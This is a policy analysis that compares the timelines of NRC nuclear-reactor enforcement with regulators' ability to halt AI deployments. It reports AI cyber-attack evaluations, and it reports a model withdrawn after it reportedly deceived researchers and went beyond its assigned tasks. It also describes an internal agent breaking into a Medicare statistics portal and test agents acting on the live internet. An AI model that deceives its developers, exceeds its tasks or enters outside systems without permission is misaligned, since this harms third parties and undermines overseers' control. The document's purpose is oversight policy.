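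The threaded piping, the incomplete overhaul instructions and the gaps in Arkansas Nuclear One's flood barriers were underlying causes that remained after the first repair. Supplemental inspections address such causes, but only after the NRC assigns the finding its final color. A licensee can act sooner, as V.C. Summer did when it replaced its worn device before the inspection. But the second White finding there suggests that a late decision can leave some risk in place even when the broken equipment is back in service within days.

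### An end-to-end estimate

The five cases suggest these ranges, counted from discovery:

| Outcome | One White finding | Yellow or Red findings |
|---|---|---|
| Condition made safe | Same day to 11 months | About a week, or the reactor is already shut |
| Color final | 6–14 months | About 15 months |
| Case closed | 9–26 months | 3–5 years |

To estimate the time from the first warning, add anything from a few months to 19 years.

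These ranges come from five cases, which are far too few to give an average. Well-documented cases also tend to be unusual. Davis-Besse and Arkansas Nuclear One produced long paper trails because they were among the most serious cases the NRC has handled since 2000. The V.C. Summer generator case is included because it ran late, unlike most of the findings the NRC settled in 2023.

The two recent cases have the opposite bias, toward faster closure. A case that began in the summer of 2025 could have a complete record by late 2026 only if it moved fairly quickly, and slower cases from the same months may still be open. The low end of the White range for closure is therefore probably shorter than is typical.

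The estimate for the final color is the most reliable of the three, because we can check it against the NRC's yearly results. About seven in ten potentially serious findings met the 255-day goal from 2021 to 2023, so six to eight months is probably normal and 14 or 15 months is slow. At least one case, Columbia's, took longer.

A few days is a better guide to how long it takes to make a condition safe than the 11 months at Watts Bar. Of the five White findings on the NRC list for 2025, three concerned backup diesel generators and one an electrical breaker, all equipment that operators have strong reasons to restore quickly. The fifth, at Watts Bar, concerned emergency planning.

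The closure range for Yellow and Red findings is the weakest part of the estimate because it is based on only two plants, both with problems far beyond the original fault, and on rules that the NRC has since changed. A plant with a single Yellow finding would now go to Column 3 and could finish much sooner. The invented generator case would take about 20 months under the NRC's current goals, but none of the five real cases is similar enough to test that figure.

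## What would such a lag mean for halting an AI deployment?

A regulator that graded AI problems at the NRC's pace would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, now release new AI models every few weeks or months. A reactor runs for decades, so a color rating that arrives eight months late still applies to the same plant.

An AI model is a trained program whose behavior depends on many numbers called weights. A company can run a model on its own servers and give customers access over the internet, or it can publish the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks using websites and other software with little supervision. Halting a deployment can mean cutting off public access, stopping agents that the developer uses internally, or blocking a release.

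### 255 days of AI progress

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records the first success on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The model did not complete a second test network, Cooling Tower.

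OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to beat The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview beat both networks, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had already supplied that version to its partners.

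AISI then built harder networks. One, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12.

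| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 13 May | AISI reports that a newer version has beaten both of its networks | 36 |
| 1 December | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have beaten its hardest network | 238 |
| 18 December | An NRC-style grading case opened on 7 April would be due | 255 |

So a regulator that opened a case on Mythos Preview the day it was announced could still be working on it, and be on time, after a rival company's models had beaten a much harder test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had active defenders. These limits applied at both ends of the period, so they do not explain the improvement.

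AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, using the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives its February 2026 estimate, which was that the length manageable with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. As 255 days is about 8.38 months, the growth over one NRC grading period would be:

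2^(8.38 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.4

In November 2025, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months, which would have made the growth about 2.1-fold. A regulator relying on that estimate would have misjudged how much the models would change before it finished its work.

### What a verdict on the old model is worth

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, released two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, five to nine weeks after that confirmation.

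Suppose OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, and a regulator had found the same problems on 28 September. On the NRC's timetable, the final verdict would be due on 10 June 2027. Most users would probably have moved to GPT-6.2 Astra more than six months earlier.

The late verdict could still support a penalty, set a precedent, and protect customers who had kept the old version. It could also reveal a fault in how the company trains or tests its models, much as the missed relay in the invented generator case pointed to a weak maintenance program. If the new model came from the same flawed training method, a finding against the old one would be a good reason to examine it too.

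A favorable finding loses its value faster than a finding of danger, which even when old helps the regulator decide where to look. Tests showing that GPT-5.6 Sol could not beat Zero Energy would have been correct, but they would have given false comfort about GPT-6 Astra.

This has already happened with an outside review. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was low. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 31 days before the review. In AISI's tests, the new model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for Opus 4.6.

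The time between AI releases is only one way to judge whether a regulator is too slow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. If a company takes two years to rebuild its work around AI agents, a regulator that spends eight months studying the consequences may still be early.

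This argument works well for effects that depend on many people changing how they work, such as effects on jobs or schools. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because one attacker with a capable model can do harm without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. It also doesn't cover accidents inside the developer's own systems, which can happen before the public has used the model.

### How long AI cases have taken so far

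On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Most of the dates below come from government emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

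| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | 92 |
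| By 24 September | The government makes it public | Up to 97 |

OpenAI found the incident by reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell the Australians. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for about a day and a half. Senior officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

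Grading caused none of this delay. The portal stayed open to the same attack for almost three months because Services Australia didn't know about the weakness. It could have repaired the portal without knowing how serious the breach was, just as a nuclear licensee can repair a pump before the NRC assigns a color. If an NRC-style clock had started when OpenAI recorded the incident, a final grade would be due on 24 April 2027.

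By contrast, AISI's staff contained its own accident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it seven days later. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff were watching the network and controlled the systems on which the agents ran, so they needed no one's permission to stop the agents.

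Reviews of a company's safety claims have taken months. On 14 August Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two parts of it:

- On 20 October, 97 days after the July cutoff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
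- On 5 November, 113 days after the cutoff, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

Both reviews were far quicker than the NRC's 255 days. But an early warning is much less useful when it comes 16 weeks late, and the October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report.

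The August report also disclosed a fault that had lasted much longer. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of the gap about four months after it ended. As in several of the nuclear cases, a safeguard was out of service for a long time, and faster grading would not have revealed the problem sooner.

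### A report is not a halt

Two US states have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, gives 72 hours for New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and 15 days for California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Under SB 53, a developer has only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If both laws had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the deadlines would have been:

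| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| When OpenAI sent its email | – | 10 September |

If they had applied, New York's deadline would have saved 26 days and California's 14. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. In practice, the deadlines would probably not have helped. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways, so a breach like this one would probably not count. The reports also go to state officials, who would have had to pass the news on to Australia.

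A developer that reports an incident can keep running the model. To stop it, someone in government has to read the report, decide whether the danger is continuing, and find a legal power to act. NRC inspectors can rely on a license that already specifies when the plant must shut down. New York and California enforce their AI laws mainly through civil penalties, and neither state licenses AI models or has an equivalent of the NRC's shutdown order. New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold.

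### Who can order a model withdrawn?

The European Union has the most explicit power. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to act against general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. A full case could proceed as follows:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents, perhaps after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.
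2. If the documents do not settle the matter, or the scientists have raised a serious risk, the Commission evaluates the model. It can demand technical access, including to source code.
3. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any commitments that the company offers binding.
4. The Commission can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

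Binding commitments would work much like the NRC's confirmatory action letters. The Act sets no overall time limit for these steps. The Commission could in principle move from the first to the fourth within weeks, but a company could make the case last much longer by disputing the evidence. The power applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it might not cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

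The Act has a separate route for AI systems, meaning finished products such as hiring tools. If a market surveillance authority, usually a national body, finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules, it can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the system provisionally. Other EU countries and the Commission then normally have three months to object, and the Commission must settle any dispute within six months. The system stays off that country's market in the meantime.

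Regulators can also use older laws to halt an AI deployment. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data immediately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after making changes. The authority announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, almost 21 months after the block, and OpenAI said it would appeal. As at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the regulator halted the activity within days but took well over a year to decide on a penalty.

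The US Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 2021 settlement with the agency, the photo company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. This power depends on consumer protection law, so it suits cases of false claims or misused data better than cases where a model has a dangerous ability. Congress could create a stronger power. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares a leaked draft bill from Anthropic with the Frontier Act, another federal proposal. He doubts that Anthropic's version would be better than no law, because it would override so much state legislation.

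Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. Britain's AISI, which keeps finding dangerous abilities, has no comparable power because it is a research organization inside a government department. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

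A hosted model is easier to stop than a reactor. The developer can cut off public access in minutes, and an idle server, unlike the fuel in a shut-down reactor, doesn't need cooling to stay safe. Stopping every copy inside the company is harder, because staff may be running thousands of agents for research and testing. An order that covers only public access would leave those agents running.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A regulator could order the company to take down its own copy, but other people would still have theirs. Grading a problem after release can help the regulator decide penalties and warn possible victims, but it can do almost nothing to stop the model.

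Published weights also weaken an order against a hosted model. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and it has since measured a smaller gap. The NRC's 255 days is in the middle of that range, so by the time a regulator that slow had finished grading a hosted model, anyone might have been able to download one with similar abilities. AISI cautions that the newer results do not show whether models with published weights will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

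The NRC can estimate how much a broken generator adds to the yearly chance of core damage (the ΔCDF), because engineers know how a plant's parts work together and have records of how often they fail. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests.

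AISI's results are more concrete, but they measure the model's ability. To turn "12 successes in 12 runs" into a yearly risk, an analyst would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards will fail, and how many real networks are as exposed as the simulated one. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the NRC's color bands are only a factor of ten wide.

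A regulator without a risk number could still grade problems using written criteria, as the NRC did for the loudspeakers at Watts Bar. A rule for AI might set a minimum grade for any case where an agent enters an outside system without permission. The rule would be crude, and lawyers would argue over words like "enters" and "permission". But it would be quick to apply, and nobody would have to predict a catastrophe.

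AI companies have no technical specifications, only thresholds they write themselves. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model's cyber ability is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level. It released the model with safeguards, and AISI's December results support the Critical rating.

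A reactor operator whose equipment falls below a limit has to restore it or shut down within a set time. OpenAI could decide for itself what to do when it reached its threshold, though it may have been right that its safeguards were good enough. A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such updates may be sensible as knowledge improves, but a nuclear licensee needs the NRC's approval to change its technical specifications.

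### Inspectors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

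Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. It could veto the October review, which METR did under older terms.

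In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the removals mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

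*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges' most important objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. By contrast, an NRC resident inspector works for the government and does not need the licensee's invitation.

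The objection about authority is correct, but giving individual inspectors more authority would not be enough. NRC resident inspectors do not order shutdowns themselves. Their questions can lead to a shutdown because the plant's license limits how long it may run with inoperable equipment. An evaluator at an AI company could ask an equally good question without any rule requiring the company to act on the answer. Embedded evaluators should mainly shorten the time that problems stay hidden. They could shorten the rest of the process only if binding limits were also in place.

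### Three designs for a faster halt

The NRC's practice offers three ways to connect evidence to a halt. The times in this table start when someone discovers the problem.

| Design | NRC counterpart | What triggers the halt | Likely time to a halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Technical specifications | An event or measurement named in the rule | Hours or days | Misses problems that nobody foresaw |
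| Provisional suspension, then review | Immediately effective order | An official's judgment that the danger is serious | About 7 to 10 days, going by Peach Bottom and Italy | Stops some models that are safe |
| Grading before action | Significance determination process | A final grade | Six months or more | The model may already be obsolete |

**Limits set in advance** work best for events that are easy to recognize. A rule might require a developer to stop an agent and all similar ones within 24 hours of learning that the agent has entered an outside system without permission. The developer could restart them once it had found and fixed the cause. The regulator would not have to prove how dangerous the agents were. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to stop such agents by 13 August at the latest.

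The rule would not have prevented the breach in June or revealed it any sooner. Nuclear plants reduce the problem of late discovery with compulsory tests at fixed intervals. A regulator could likewise require developers to search their agents' records for break-ins every week. If the search worked, it would have cut the time the breach went undetected from as much as 54 days to about seven. Companies would also have less reason to avoid looking, because failing to search would be a violation.

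**Provisional suspension** is for dangers that no rule anticipated. The regulator stops the model on preliminary evidence, and the company can challenge the decision afterwards. A tendency to deceive, as reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, may be hard to define in advance but clear enough to act on when testers see it. The regulator would need a minimum standard of evidence, an independent reviewer, and a firm end date unless the reviewer renews the suspension. The NRC's version has no firm end date, and Peach Bottom's two reactors stayed shut for more than two years.

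A suspension should also apply to any version of the model that shares the dangerous behavior, whatever its name, until the company shows that a new version is different. About a month after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied its partners with a noticeably stronger version under the same name. A developer could just as easily give a new name to a model with the old fault.

**Grading before action** gives the company the best chance to correct mistakes before it suffers any loss, and it produces a reasoned decision that the regulator can use for penalties and for comparing cases. But even the fastest of the five nuclear cases took 176 days to reach a final color. That is too slow to be the normal way to stop a hosted model, and too late for a model with published weights. A regulator can still grade the problem carefully once the model is off, without exposing the public to it in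 the meantime.

If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the review has to come before release, whatever design the regulator prefers. This is the only case where waiting for a grade could be safer than acting quickly, because the model stays on the developer's servers meanwhile.

### The cost of false alarms

A regulator that acts on early evidence will sometimes be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a concern is justified, *h* the harm per day if it is justified and the model keeps running, and *c* the cost per day of suspending the model. Suspension is worthwhile when:

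*p* × *h* > *c*

If a suspension costs $1 million a day and the regulator is 75% sure of the danger, the harm has to exceed about $1.3 million a day to justify it. If the regulator is only 1% sure, the harm has to exceed $100 million a day. A small chance of a very large disaster can therefore justify a halt, but without an equivalent of ΔCDF, the regulator would often have to guess both *p* and *h*.

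About 24% of the NRC's potentially serious findings from 2021 to 2023 ended as Green, which gives a rough idea of how often preliminary judgments are wrong. If an AI regulator had the same error rate and suspended 100 models, about 24 of the suspensions would be mistaken. Those models would lose a total of 6,120 days of use if each review took 255 days, or 336 days if each took 14. The error rate for AI could easily be higher, since the NRC has had decades of practice and much better tools.

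Long suspensions are especially harmful to AI companies because new models replace old ones so quickly. OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra ready in nine weeks or less, so a three-month "provisional" suspension could last for a model's whole time as the company's best product, and winning the review would then do the company little good. A regulator that wants to act provisionally has to finish its reviews within a few weeks, which requires technical staff who know the models before a case begins.

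Suspending a strong model could make other people less safe. AISI points out that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders find and fix weaknesses, so some flaws could go unrepaired for longer. Harsh treatment could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own search, and a rule should not punish it more than a company that never searched. The NRC addresses this by reducing fines for licensees that find and correct their own violations.

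A narrow order can reduce most of these costs. The NRC can modify a license without suspending it, and an AI regulator could cut a developer's agents off from the open internet while leaving its chat service running. In the Medicare case, such an order would have stopped the dangerous activity and disrupted service for few of OpenAI's customers, because the agent was internal and the public had never used it.
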